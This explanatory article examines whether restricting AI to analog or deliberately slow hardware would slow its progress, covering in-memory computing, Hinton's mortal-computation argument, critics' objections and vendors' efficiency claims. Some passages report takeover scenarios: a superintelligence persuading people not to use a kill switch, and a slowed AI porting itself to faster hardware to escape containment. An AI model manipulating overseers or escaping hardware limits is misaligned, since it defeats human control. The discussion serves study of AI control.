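# Could restricting AI to analog or other limited hardware slow its progress?

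## How digital and analog computers run a neural network

Computer hardware comes in two broad types, digital and analog, and nearly all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on digital machines. A digital computer represents numbers as discrete bits, zeros and ones, so the same program gives the same result on any copy of the machine. An analog computer represents numbers as continuous physical quantities such as voltage, current or light intensity. People used analog machines to predict tides and solve differential equations before digital ones replaced them. The energy demands of AI have revived interest in analog computing.

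In mathematical principle, restricting AI to analog hardware would not slow its progress, because an idealised analog computer can compute whatever an idealised digital one can, and vice versa. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) sets out this theorem. (Several of its authors work for anabrid, which makes analog computers, but the theorem is older than the article.) The analog machine in the theorem is a network of adders, multipliers and integrators, of the kind that Claude Shannon described in 1941. The equivalence also covers efficiency if one measures the analog machine's effort by the length of the path its voltages trace rather than by running time, since an idealised circuit can always run faster.

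An analog machine, however, needs precision where a digital one needs memory. The theorem assumes as much precision as the problem requires, but real circuits are noisy and have fairly low precision. So if analog hardware does hold AI back, it will be because of practical problems with precision, cost, or copying what a network has learned.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers, applies a simple function to the result and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the numbers in the tables, called weights, which hold what the network has learned. In a language model, the first list represents a piece of text, and the last gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

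IBM Research's *The future of analog AI hardware* describes training as a cycle of running the model, adjusting its weights based on the results, and running it again until it is accurate enough. The hard part is knowing which of perhaps billions of weights to change, and by how much. The standard method, backpropagation, works backward through the layers from the error in the output, computing how each weight contributed to that error and adjusting it accordingly.

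Backpropagation does two calculations at each layer, as Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues explain in *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020). One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, a result used in the preceding layer's calculations, and the other finds how the error depends on the layer's own weights. Each takes about as many operations as the layer's multiplication in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives operation counts in the same ratio for a language model's output layer.

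Inference means using a trained network to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass and doesn't change the weights. A developer rarely trains a model but runs it for every query, and Ulmann and colleagues put inference at more than 90% of total energy and cost in some large deployments. Most makers of analog AI chips target inference for that reason, and because it is easier than training.

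Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. Multiplying a list of k numbers by a table with k rows and n columns takes kn multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2kn FLOP. In Llama, Meta's family of language models, a typical table in the attention layers has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, according to *AxLLM* (2025). Such a table holds almost 17 million weights, and processing one token with it takes about 34 million FLOP.

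Multiplications of this kind make up nearly all of the arithmetic. Ivanov and colleagues counted the operations in training one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that matrix multiplication (multiplying by a table of numbers) accounted for 99.80% of them. It took only 61% of the running time, because the graphics processors (GPUs) spent the rest on small steps in which moving data took longer than calculating. Those GPUs are now several generations old, but *FlashQuant* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication also dominates both the number of arithmetic operations and the running time in typical use of large language models (inference).

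Some of these multiplications don't use stored weights, however. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others in the text, multiplies lists of numbers that the model has just produced. *LEAP* (2025) compares the number of fixed weights in a single attention layer with the number of temporary values it generates. If D is the length of the list for one token and S is the number of tokens, the layer has 4D² fixed weights and generates 5SD + S² temporary values as it runs. When S equals D, there are two fixed weights for every three temporary values, and the share of temporary values grows as the text gets longer. This is a drawback for any hardware that stores a table in place and is slow to rewrite it.

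### Multiplying with bits and with currents

A digital chip stores each weight as a string of bits; 8 bits can represent 256 values. The chip fetches the weight from memory, multiplies it by the input number in a multiplier circuit, and adds the product to a running total. In the US Department of Energy's *2024 Analog Computing for Science Workshop Position Papers*, Sapan Agarwal and colleagues, mostly of Sandia National Laboratories, say that one such multiplier takes thousands of transistors. Each transistor only has to settle into one of two states, so a small voltage disturbance doesn't change the answer.

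GPUs run many of these circuits side by side. For language models, moving the weights from memory to the circuits often takes longer than the arithmetic. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches*, point out that the chip typically uses each weight only once per token, so it must keep fetching new ones. When the chip processes several users' requests together, it can use each fetched weight for all of them, but it must still fetch each user's attention data separately.

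Analog in-memory computing stores the weights as physical properties of memory cells and multiplies by them in place. The usual layout is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell's conductance, a measure of how readily it lets current through, represents a weight. The rows carry the input numbers as voltages, and the columns carry the outputs.

Two laws of circuits then do the arithmetic. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it, which is a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a shared wire add up, which gives the sum. The current out of column j is therefore

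Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ × Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is the voltage on row i and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j. Take a grid with two rows and two columns, conductances in millisiemens (mS) and currents in milliamperes (mA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 0.1 V | 1 mS gives 0.1 mA | 2 mS gives 0.2 mA |
| Row 2, input 0.2 V | 3 mS gives 0.6 mA | 4 mS gives 0.8 mA |
| Current out of the column | 0.7 mA | 1.0 mA |

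A digital chip would compute 0.7 and 1.0 with four multiplications and two additions. The crossbar does all six operations at once, as soon as the currents settle. A larger table needs more cells, but an ideal array still takes a single step, as *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) shows.

Conductance cannot be negative but weights often are, so designers use separate positive and negative columns and subtract the negative column's current from the positive column's. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) describes this arrangement. A 1 mS cell in the positive column and a 3 mS cell in the negative column could represent a weight of −2.

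Small errors in a cell's conductance carry through to the output. In the example, if the 3 mS cell comes out at 3.1 mS, the first column delivers 0.72 mA instead of 0.70 mA, and nothing in the circuit detects the difference.

### Digital parts in analog chips

The rest of the computer works in bits, so digital-to-analog converters must turn the input numbers into voltages for the array, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) must turn its output currents back into numbers. These conversions take a lot of energy and time, and Agarwal and colleagues note that both grow exponentially with the number of bits. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) explains that some chips avoid the need for precise input voltages by feeding the input in one bit at a time, or as pulses of varying length. On the output side, engineers speak of an "ADC wall",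 the point at which conversion takes more resources than the analog calculation it serves. A chip could avoid this problem by keeping its signals analog from the first layer to the last, but the signals would then have to remain usable despite the noise added by every layer.

According to IBM Research, a research chip that IBM announced in 2023 has 64 cores, each with a grid of 256 by 256 cells made of phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. Each core also has digital circuits for the simple functions between layers. A larger digital processor sits in the middle of the chip, and digital links connect everything. *Deep neural network inference with a 64-core in-memory compute chip*, IBM's summary of the design, lists 256 ADCs per core, or 16,384 in total. At one weight per cell, the chip can hold about 4.2 million weights, so a single Llama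 table of the size above would fill four chips.

An "analog AI chip" is usually a mixed chip that multiplies by the weights in analog and does most other things digitally. The organisers' report in the *2024 Analog Computing for Science Workshop Position Papers* predicts that analog devices will accelerate certain kinds of calculation inside conventional computers rather than take over general-purpose computing. Fully analog products exist for small jobs. *Analog Computers, Part 2* (Maddison, 2026), a survey in the electronics magazine *Silicon Chip*, mentions one from Aspinity that detects sounds such as breaking glass and then wakes a digital processor.

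### The main types of hardware

**Resistive memory.** IBM's chip stores each weight as the resistance of a memory cell. Mythic uses flash memory cells as adjustable resistors. Its M1076 chip stores about 80 million weights, according to Maddison, and each of its 76 tiles pairs an analog array with a small digital processor. EnCharge AI has a related design that stores the weights as bits in ordinary digital memory and does the arithmetic by charging capacitors and letting the charge even out between them. All three designs mix analog and digital computation.

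**Photonic machines** calculate with light. In an experimental computer that Microsoft built in 2025, a row of tiny lamps supplies the inputs as brightness, a modulator performs analog multiplication by dimming each beam according to a weight, and sensors add up the light. Light is poor at a network's other functions, so electronics usually handle those. Lightmatter's Envise chip also uses digital silicon for memory and control. Tsinghua University's ACCEL is closer to purely analog. It passes an image through patterned layers and on to an analog circuit with no ADC in between, but it specialises in vision.

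**Neuromorphic** computers imitate the brain in their design, and they can be digital, analog or a mix of the two. Many neuromorphic chips run spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses and can stay idle between them. DYNAP-SE2, from Zurich, combines 1,024 analog neurons with digital routing of the pulses. Deep South, an Australian machine built to simulate the brain, is entirely digital.

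In an **oscillator** computer, the state of each unit is the phase of a repeating signal, or how far the signal is through its cycle. The units influence one another through adjustable connections until the system settles. A phase of zero then represents one value and a phase of half a cycle represents another, so the analog process gives a discrete answer. These devices are called oscillator Ising machines, after a model of magnetism. Designers have mainly wanted them for optimisation, such as choosing the best combination from a huge number of yes-or-no options, which is a different task from running language models.

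### Three meanings of "slowing AI"

Limiting hardware could slow AI in three ways. It could cause a one-time setback, after which progress resumes at its old pace. It could lower the rate of progress, so that the delay keeps growing. Or it could put a permanent ceiling on how capable AI can become on the permitted hardware.

Some invented numbers show how far these diverge. Suppose that the useful compute available to developers would otherwise double every year. One rule cuts it by a factor of eight, once. Another stretches the doubling time to two years. A third lets it grow as before until it reaches eight times the starting level, and no further. The table gives the number of years by which developers trail the path without a rule:

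| Effect of the rule | After 6 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setback (a factor of eight) | 3 years behind | 3 years behind |
| Lower rate (doubling every two years) | 3 years behind | 6 years behind |
| Ceiling (eight times the starting level) | 3 years behind | 9 years behind |

After six years, the delays caused by the rules are too similar to tell apart, but after twelve, one rule has caused three times as much delay as another.

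A hardware limit could cause a setback, a slower rate of progress or a ceiling, depending on what is wrong with the hardware. If the permitted machines did the same work at a fixed multiple of the cost, the result would be a setback. If they improved more slowly than the forbidden ones, the rate would fall. There would be a ceiling only if the permitted machines could not do something at any price, which is a stronger claim. The best-known claim close to this is Geoffrey Hinton's, that networks trained in analog hardware could not be copied or share what they learn with each other.

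## The view that analog hardware would hold AI back

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce backpropagation and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, worked at Google until 2023. While there, he looked for ways to build analog language models that would use much less power than digital ones. He said in an interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of his quotations, that this work made him "fully realize the advantage of being digital".

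Hinton was at first hopeful about analog hardware. His 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, introduced the term mortal computation for learning that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware. The learned weights are useful only on that machine, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024). A digital network is immortal because anyone who has kept the weights can load them onto new machines. Giving up that ability might be worthwhile if it made hardware cheap and low-power. By 2023, Hinton was using the same contrast to explain why digital AI worried him. Notes on his talk *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024) describe a slide that calls the difference between digital and analog networks "so scary".

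### Hinton's premises

The fullest short statement of the argument is Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a lecture abstract from November 2023. He had made nearly the same case in Cambridge that May, in a lecture whose summary appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). It has five premises:

1. An analog computer can learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, and can run on very little power.
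2. The weights it learns are then useless on any other machine.
3. It can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which is slow.
4. Copies of a digital network can each study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.
5. Backpropagation, which digital computers can run, works much better on large networks than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

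Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

An example shows why quirks prevent copying. Suppose two analog machines each have a cell that should multiply its input by 1.00. The cell in machine A responds 10% too strongly, and the one in machine B responds 20% too weakly. Neither machine has a record of its cell's error, but each adjusts the cell during training until the output is right.

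| Setting used | Result on machine A | Result on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| The one each machine learned (A: 0.91, B: 1.25) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's setting on both machines (0.91) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| The average of the two settings (1.08) | 1.19 | 0.86 |

Digital copies don't have this problem. If two copies share a weight of 0.50, each can compute a change to it from its own data. When one computes an increase of 0.04 and the other a decrease of 0.02, both apply the average, an increase of 0.01, so each ends up with a weight of 0.51 that reflects both sets of data.

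An engineer who knew that machine B's cell was 20% too weak could correct for it and still copy the weight. Hinton's argument therefore requires quirks that are too numerous or too interdependent to measure. Kleiner points out that Hinton's 2022 paper can be read in two ways. Mortal computation might be ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't know, in which case better measurement would make the network copyable. Or it might use physical properties that no ordinary program could capture.

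In *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point. An exact copy of the weights wouldn't behave identically to the original, but engineers could scan the chip, have a trained program convert the scan for the new hardware, and then train the copy to imitate the original. This should work better than imitation alone. The proposal was a conjecture, and experiments on copying trained analog networks are a better guide.

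The argument also doesn't apply to most analog AI chips, which are built only for inference. They aren't doing mortal computation, since the original weights survive on the digital computer that trained them. A rule requiring analog hardware wouldn't make AI mortal unless it also prevented training on digital computers.

The premise about backpropagation has a similar basis. The backward pass needs an accurate description of what the forward pass did, which isn't available when the hardware has unknown quirks. An analog machine therefore needs a learning method that works without one. Hinton's own attempt, the forward-forward algorithm, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data, and each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. He still thinks backpropagation scales much better than any such method.

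### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton often puts numbers on the difference between pooling and teaching. In a podcast of June 2026, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their updates. A sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to *Geoffrey Hinton: How LLMs Actually Understand Language*, a summary of one of his talks. To convey as much in sentences would take

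10¹² bits ÷ 10² bits per sentence = 10¹⁰ sentences,

or ten billion. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without ever stopping, would need almost 1,600 years.

However, the trillion bits measure how much the copies send, and the copies may learn far less. They all start from the same weights, so one copy's update can't give the others more information about its data than the data contained. If a copy has just read a million sentences of 100 bits each, its update holds at most 100 million bits of information about them, however many numbers it sends. It would have to read ten billion such sentences to have a trillion bits to pass on.

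Analog computers also needn't teach each other at a hundred bits every few seconds, which is the pace of human speech. Hinton's evidence that education is "slow and painful" comes from people. If one machine could produce a thousand sentences a second and another could learn from them as fast, ten billion sentences would take about 116 days rather than 1,600 years, though that is still slow compared with copying a file.

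The abstract on the University of Bristol's page for Hinton's June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* gives a more modest figure, describing digital networks as "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information. It gives this as one reason that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. In a television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton added that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in the brain. He took this to suggest that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into each connection. But they have also read far more text than any person could, so their greater knowledge could come from more reading rather than a better way of learning. This may not matter much for the argument about hardware, because dividing the text among many copies is what makes it possible to read so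 much.

### From better digital learning to safer analog AI

Hinton concludes that digital computers learn better than brains. In his lecture abstracts of 2023 and 2025, he doesn't go on to claim that society could make AI slower or safer by confining it to analog hardware. He ends the November 2023 abstract by writing that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. *Frontiers of AI*, a set of notes on a lecture he gave in Toronto in June 2025, has the purely practical conclusion that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

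His later proposals follow the same direction as the 2023 abstract. At a conference in August 2025, he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He told Zhao (2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*) that a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one, and that this works because evolution made the mother care. He concluded that developers should build AI that cares more about people than about itself. He was still calling for this in New York in late May 2026, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

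Hinton told Zhao that making AI unable to take over is not the real issue, because an AI much smarter than people could do so if it wanted to. He dismissed kill switches because such an AI would talk the person in charge out of using one. If he is right, a hardware limit would help only by keeping AI from becoming that intelligent. He also expects governments to cooperate on making AI that doesn't want control, but not on making it smarter, since each wants the smartest AI for itself. A hardware limit would require them to accept less intelligent AI than they could otherwise build.

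Someone could still use Hinton's premises to argue for a limit. Suppose 10,000 digital copies of a network train on different data for a year and pool the results. One analog machine that learned at the same speed would need 10,000 years to cover the same data. A group of analog machines could divide the data, but they would then have to teach one another what they had learned, and teach it again to every replacement. If the premises hold, progress that depends on learning from huge amounts of data would be much slower.

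The premises don't imply that analog AI would stop at the human level, though. Brains are mortal and analog by Hinton's account, so such hardware can reach human intelligence. An analog computer could also be larger than a brain, run faster and last longer. And people have accumulated knowledge over centuries despite having to teach it afresh to every generation. Mortality is a reason to expect slower progress, and how much slower depends on how fast one machine can teach another.

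Low power use, which is part of the same argument, could even counteract a slowdown. *Mortal Computation* (2023) builds on Hinton's idea and argues that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may require mortal computation. The gears to ascension worries that such hardware could surpass human intelligence per watt sooner than digital chips would, and adds that it may not have to be mortal to do so. On this view, most of the benefit comes from calculating inside the memory, which a copyable chip can also do.

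Developers have little reason to choose mortal hardware for its own sake. A commenter on the same post said that for every use they could think of, a copyable digital model would work better and cost less in the long run, unless mortal hardware became cheaper by several orders of magnitude. If that is right, then without such a drop in price, mortal AI would become the norm only if a law required it.

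### Huszár's two objections

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has questioned two of the premises. On pooling, he argues that having many copies helps little if each copy learns little from each example. Neural networks have typically needed far more examples than people to learn the same thing.

Whether this matters depends on how much each copy learns. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 copies each learn a thousandth as much from an example as a person would. If nothing they learn overlaps, together they learn ten times as much as a person who sees the same number of examples as each copy. If each copy learns only a hundred-thousandth as much, together they learn a tenth as much as the person. Overlap reduces both figures, since copies that read similar texts will often learn the same thing.

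In 2023, Hinton thought the gap in learning speed had closed. Fortune (2023) reported his argument that systems like GPT-4, once trained, pick up new things very quickly, much as a trained physicist grasps a new experimental result faster than a high-school student would. But a chatbot that learns something from a conversation doesn't normally change its weights. It refers back to the text of the conversation instead. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, an article in the Korean news outlet OhmyNews, uses this fact to dispute Hinton's claim that copies of a model learn and share at once, so that whenever one learns anything, "all the others know it", as MIT Sloan reported. It argues that today's language models do nearly all their learning before release, and that their copies don't update one another as they serve users.

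That criticism is fair for chatbots in use, but not for training, in which developers routinely have many copies process different data and combine their updates. The article also raises the possibility that one server's data will call for lowering a weight and another's for raising it. That conflict occurs at every step of training, and averaging the updates resolves it. The article points out that digital chips often differ slightly in their rounding, but this matters little because a network's weights still work on all of them, whereas mortal weights would not.

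So part of Huszár's objection still stands. The quick learning that impressed Hinton happens in a model's temporary memory, while the learning that copies pool by averaging is slow and needs many examples. This has mattered less for general knowledge than one might have feared, because developers had enormous amounts of text and enough copies to process it. It matters more where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases or costly experiments, because extra copies don't help when there is little data to divide among them. An analog machine that learned as much from each example as a person does would be at little disadvantage there, and might do better.

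Huszár also objects that researchers' failure so far to find an analog learning method that scales as well as backpropagation doesn't show that none exists. Hinton allows for this, since he compares backpropagation only with methods "yet found". The brain is some evidence that a good method exists, because it learns without running backpropagation on a digital computer. Hinton told Zhao that his life's mission had been to find out how the brain learns, and that he had "sort of failed".

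A policy based on this premise would therefore depend on researchers not yet knowing a good way to train analog hardware, and it would also encourage them to find one. If the law allowed only analog hardware, every AI developer would want a better training method, and a field that now attracts a small share of research could attract most of it. Experiments would have to show how close researchers are to such a method.

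### Running AI on deliberately slow hardware

Some people would limit the speed of AI instead of its ability to copy itself. *Slowed ASI*, a forum post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes running a very capable system on hardware that is slower than human thought and could not be sped up beyond a certain point. The post takes three forms of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (better thinking, faster thinking, and many minds working together) and treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and number of agents. A system with ten times the quality and a hundredth of the speed would then have a tenth of the total, and people could check its results as it worked. The post's hypothetical example is a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which took him about ten.

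Electronic analog computers would be too fast to hold AI back, so the post suggests machines that calculate with DNA, enzymes, membranes or oscillating chemical reactions. It doesn't estimate how large a network any of them could run. Its formula is also only an intuition, and a system that took a thousand years to complete one line of reasoning would be safe mainly because it was too slow to be useful.

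A commenter replied that slowing down AI on standard computers would be easier. Special hardware would have the advantage that the system couldn't simply move to a faster machine. It might still write a version of itself for ordinary computers, but the commenter thought that having to do so would be a large obstacle to a takeover. Another participant suggested that better algorithms might one day give GPT-4's performance on computers from the 1980s, in which case even very old digital machines could be too fast.

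Training a capable system on slow hardware could take impossibly long, so the post suggests starting the training on modern, fast hardware and moving the system to the slow hardware later. This creates a more immediate problem for the proposal, because a version that runs on ordinary computers would exist from the start, and anyone who kept the file could run it without rewriting anything.

Mortal analog hardware would avoid that if the system had learned everything on that hardware, since there would be no usable file to keep. But by Hinton's own account, a younger analog computer can learn by imitating an older one's outputs, and a digital network can do the same. Teaching the first digital network might be slow, but anyone could then copy it. Mortality would therefore hold AI back only while digital computers powerful enough to run that network were unavailable.

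## The view that analog hardware would speed AI up

The companies that build analog AI chips expect them to make AI cheaper and more plentiful, the opposite of what Hinton's argument would suggest. But Hinton was describing mortal computation, and most of the companies' chips are for inference, so the two views are mostly about different hardware.

### Electricity and data movement

The argument that analog chips would speed AI up starts from the claim that electricity limits how much AI developers can run. Naveen Rao, who founded the chip company Unconventional AI, has said that "AI scaling is hard because of energy", and he expects power to become the fundamental limit within a few years. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* quotes him and cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity consumption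 will exceed 1,000 terawatt-hours by the end of 2026. Rao sells an alternative to GPUs, so he has a reason to stress the problem. But US utilities plan to spend almost $1.5 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, largely to supply AI data centres. Jones (2026), in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*, calls capital spending and energy the largest hurdles to AI's success.

Designers can't get around this by running digital chips faster. Raising a chip's clock rate from 3 to 6 gigahertz typically more than doubles its power consumption, as Ulmann and colleagues explain, and clock rates have barely risen in twenty years.

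Much of the electricity goes into moving data rather than calculating with it. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* describes data movement between memory and processor as the main limit on processing time and energy use. A crossbar keeps the weights where the multiplication happens, so only the inputs and outputs have to move. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, that means moving 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

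Agarwal, Quach and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation*, calculated that a crossbar with N rows and N columns can be more energy-efficient than a conventional digital memory by a factor proportional to N. A crossbar with four times as many rows and columns would therefore have about four times the advantage. A conventional memory reads one row at a time and has to charge all the column wires for each row, while a crossbar reads every row at once and charges each column wire only once. The result is theoretical and doesn't give the saving for any particular chip.

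If electricity is the limit and moving data uses most of it, hardware that avoids moving data would let developers do far more with the same power. Most estimates of the gain come from the people developing the hardware.

### What the developers claim

**Peking University's matrix-factorisation chip** is a physical device built from resistive memory. Its lead author, Sun Zhong, says it calculates 12 times as fast as the latest digital processors and is over 200 times as energy-efficient, according to TechRider.ro, a Romanian technology site. The chip performs non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by multiplying two smaller tables that have no negative entries. A 256 by 256 image contains 65,536 numbers. A 256 by 64 table and a 64 by 256 table together contain half as many, and their product can closely approximate the image. Recommendation systems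 use this method to infer people's tastes from their ratings.

The team tested the chip on image compression and on recommendation data comparable in size to Netflix's. The circuit solves the most demanding part of the problem in one step, while a digital processor would need many. But factorising tables isn't the main computation in language models, so the 200-fold figure doesn't carry over to them. TechRider.ro also doesn't identify the digital processors in the comparison. Sun's group has a separate chip for solving matrix equations, which Peking University publicised in October 2025. The team said that, with future improvements, this chip could process data 1,000 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 GPU.

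A proposed design for attention, described by Ulmann and colleagues, is closer to what language models need. Attention's temporary values change too often for most resistive memories, so the design keeps them in gain cells, which a chip can rewrite quickly, and does both of attention's main multiplications there in analog. Compared with GPUs, it would use up to 10,000 times less energy and run up to 100 times faster, while processing text about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. These gains apply only to attention, and the rest of the model would still need its own hardware.

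**Neurophos**, a spinout from Duke University, is developing a photonic chip in which tiny modulators represent the weights and multiply by acting on beams of light. The company projects that the chip will perform 470 quadrillion FLOP per second at 1 to 2 kilowatts. Jacobs writes in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that this would be about ten times the performance of Nvidia's Rubin GPU at similar power. The projection is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. When Jacobs wrote, Neurophos was still building a proof-of-concept chip. It didn't expect to ship a product before 2028, and then only thousands of units.

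Peddie, in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, accordingly says that the chip beats GPUs "on paper". Outsiders can't check much of the design, because the company has withheld details of the surface that controls the light, as XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* points out. Some of the arithmetic is open to inspection, though. The optical core is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 elements running at 56 gigahertz. If each element does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the core reaches

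1,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 56 billion = 112 petaFLOPS.

Jacobs reports that only one core fits on the first-generation die, so the projected speed is about four times what this simple count gives. Each core may do more than the count assumes, but confirming that would require a working chip.

**Unconventional AI** released its image generator, Un-0, in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) reports that Un-0 is a set of six models with 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators. A small group of oscillators represents the type of image to generate, such as a shoe or a train, and pulls the others from random phases into a pattern. A decoder then turns the pattern into pixels. Training sets how strongly the oscillators affect one another and how fast each one oscillates.

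All these oscillators are simulated on ordinary digital hardware. Rao says the approach could eventually cut power use a thousandfold, but no chip exists on which to measure this. Krishnamoorthy's *The next substrate for intelligence*, a set of slides from Unconventional AI, presents the figure as a goal for the next five years, which would require efficiency to rise almost fourfold every year. The company's model page, *Un-0*, promises "dramatically lower energy" without giving a number.

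The simulation does show that coupled oscillators can learn to make recognisable images, and that using more oscillators improves the images. The usual measure of quality compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the score improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, it improved from 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators to 6.74 with 16,384.

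The Next Web describes the results as comparable to Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. The company itself claims less. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* quotes it as saying that Un-0's quality matches "where today's leading generative methods began" and that conventional generators are still stronger. The difference in quality also affects the energy claim, because a fair comparison would use images of equal quality.

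Krishnamoorthy gives a reason to expect the gap to close. Researchers build networks from matrix multiplications because current hardware does them well, and manufacturers optimise hardware for matrix multiplication because researchers use it. Other kinds of network may therefore look worse than they are because few people have worked on them. The argument is plausible, but it would apply equally to many ideas that turn out not to work.

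Claims of large gains in speed or efficiency are common in this field. Loughborough University's *Brain-inspired chip could make some AI tasks up to 2,000 times more efficient* adds that the researchers still need to try larger networks and noisier data. Great Sky, a company whose superconducting chips communicate with light, told Jones that it can process video over a million times as fast as conventional models on GPUs. These ratios depend heavily on the task, and a device built for one job will often beat a general-purpose processor at it by a wide margin.

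### Energy accounting

Even an accurate efficiency figure for the analog part of a machine can overstate the gain for the whole machine. Suppose an analog array takes over work that accounts for 70% of a system's energy use, and cuts the energy needed for that work 100-fold. The 70% becomes 0.7%, but the other 30% remains, so the system uses 30.7% as much energy as before, a 3.3-fold reduction.

In general, if the analog part takes over a share p of the energy use and cuts it by a factor of s, total energy falls by a factor of

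1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).

| Share of energy use taken over | Cut 10-fold | Cut 100-fold | Cut 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Once the analog part of a system is fairly efficient, improving it further saves little energy unless it does nearly all of the system's computation. The whole system can use a thousand times less energy only if everything outside the analog part uses less than 0.1% of the original total. In an oscillator machine like the one Unconventional AI plans, the parts outside would include the decoder and whatever sends the results to the user.

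The same formula applies to time. Matrix multiplication took 61% of the running time when Ivanov and colleagues tested training a BERT layer on older GPUs, so a chip that did it instantly would have trained the layer only about 2.6 times as fast. The share differs between models and between training and inference, but the smaller steps can limit the gain even if multiplication takes no time.

Analog hardware also needs energy for parts the digital system didn't have, such as converters. If the converters used another 10% of the original energy in the first example, the total saving would drop from 3.3-fold to about 2.5-fold. Higher precision would increase their energy use. In Neurophos's design, according to Jacobs, the optical core uses little power, and most of the chip's energy goes into converting between light and electricity. A more efficient core would therefore save very little.

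Some analog chips still have to move the weights. Neurophos's core has a million elements, so at one weight per element the chip would have to load a 17-million-weight table in 17 parts. A large model's weights would sit in separate memory, which Peddie says can deliver 20 terabytes per second. At half a byte per weight, that is 40 trillion weights per second. If the chip used each weight for one token, it would run at 0.08 petaFLOPS. To reach 470 petaFLOPS, it would have to use each weight for almost 5,900 tokens before fetching the next.

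This probably explains why Neurophos expects customers to use its first chips for reading prompts. A model can process all the tokens of a long prompt together, using each weight many times. When it writes an answer, it normally produces one token at a time, so the chip would need thousands of simultaneous users to stay busy. GPUs face the same problem, but a chip that calculates ten times as fast must reuse each weight ten times as much if its memory is no faster.

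The most useful figure would be the electricity a complete machine uses per token or image, compared with a current digital machine producing output of the same quality. None of the figures above measures this for a large AI model. They support the idea that analog circuits can do particular calculations using very little energy, but the saving for a whole system remains uncertain.

### Competition from better digital chips

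An analog chip also has to beat the digital chips on sale when it is released, and those will be better than today's. If digital efficiency doubled every two years, a tenfold efficiency advantage over today's digital chips would shrink to fivefold for an analog chip released in two years, and to 2.5-fold for one released in four.

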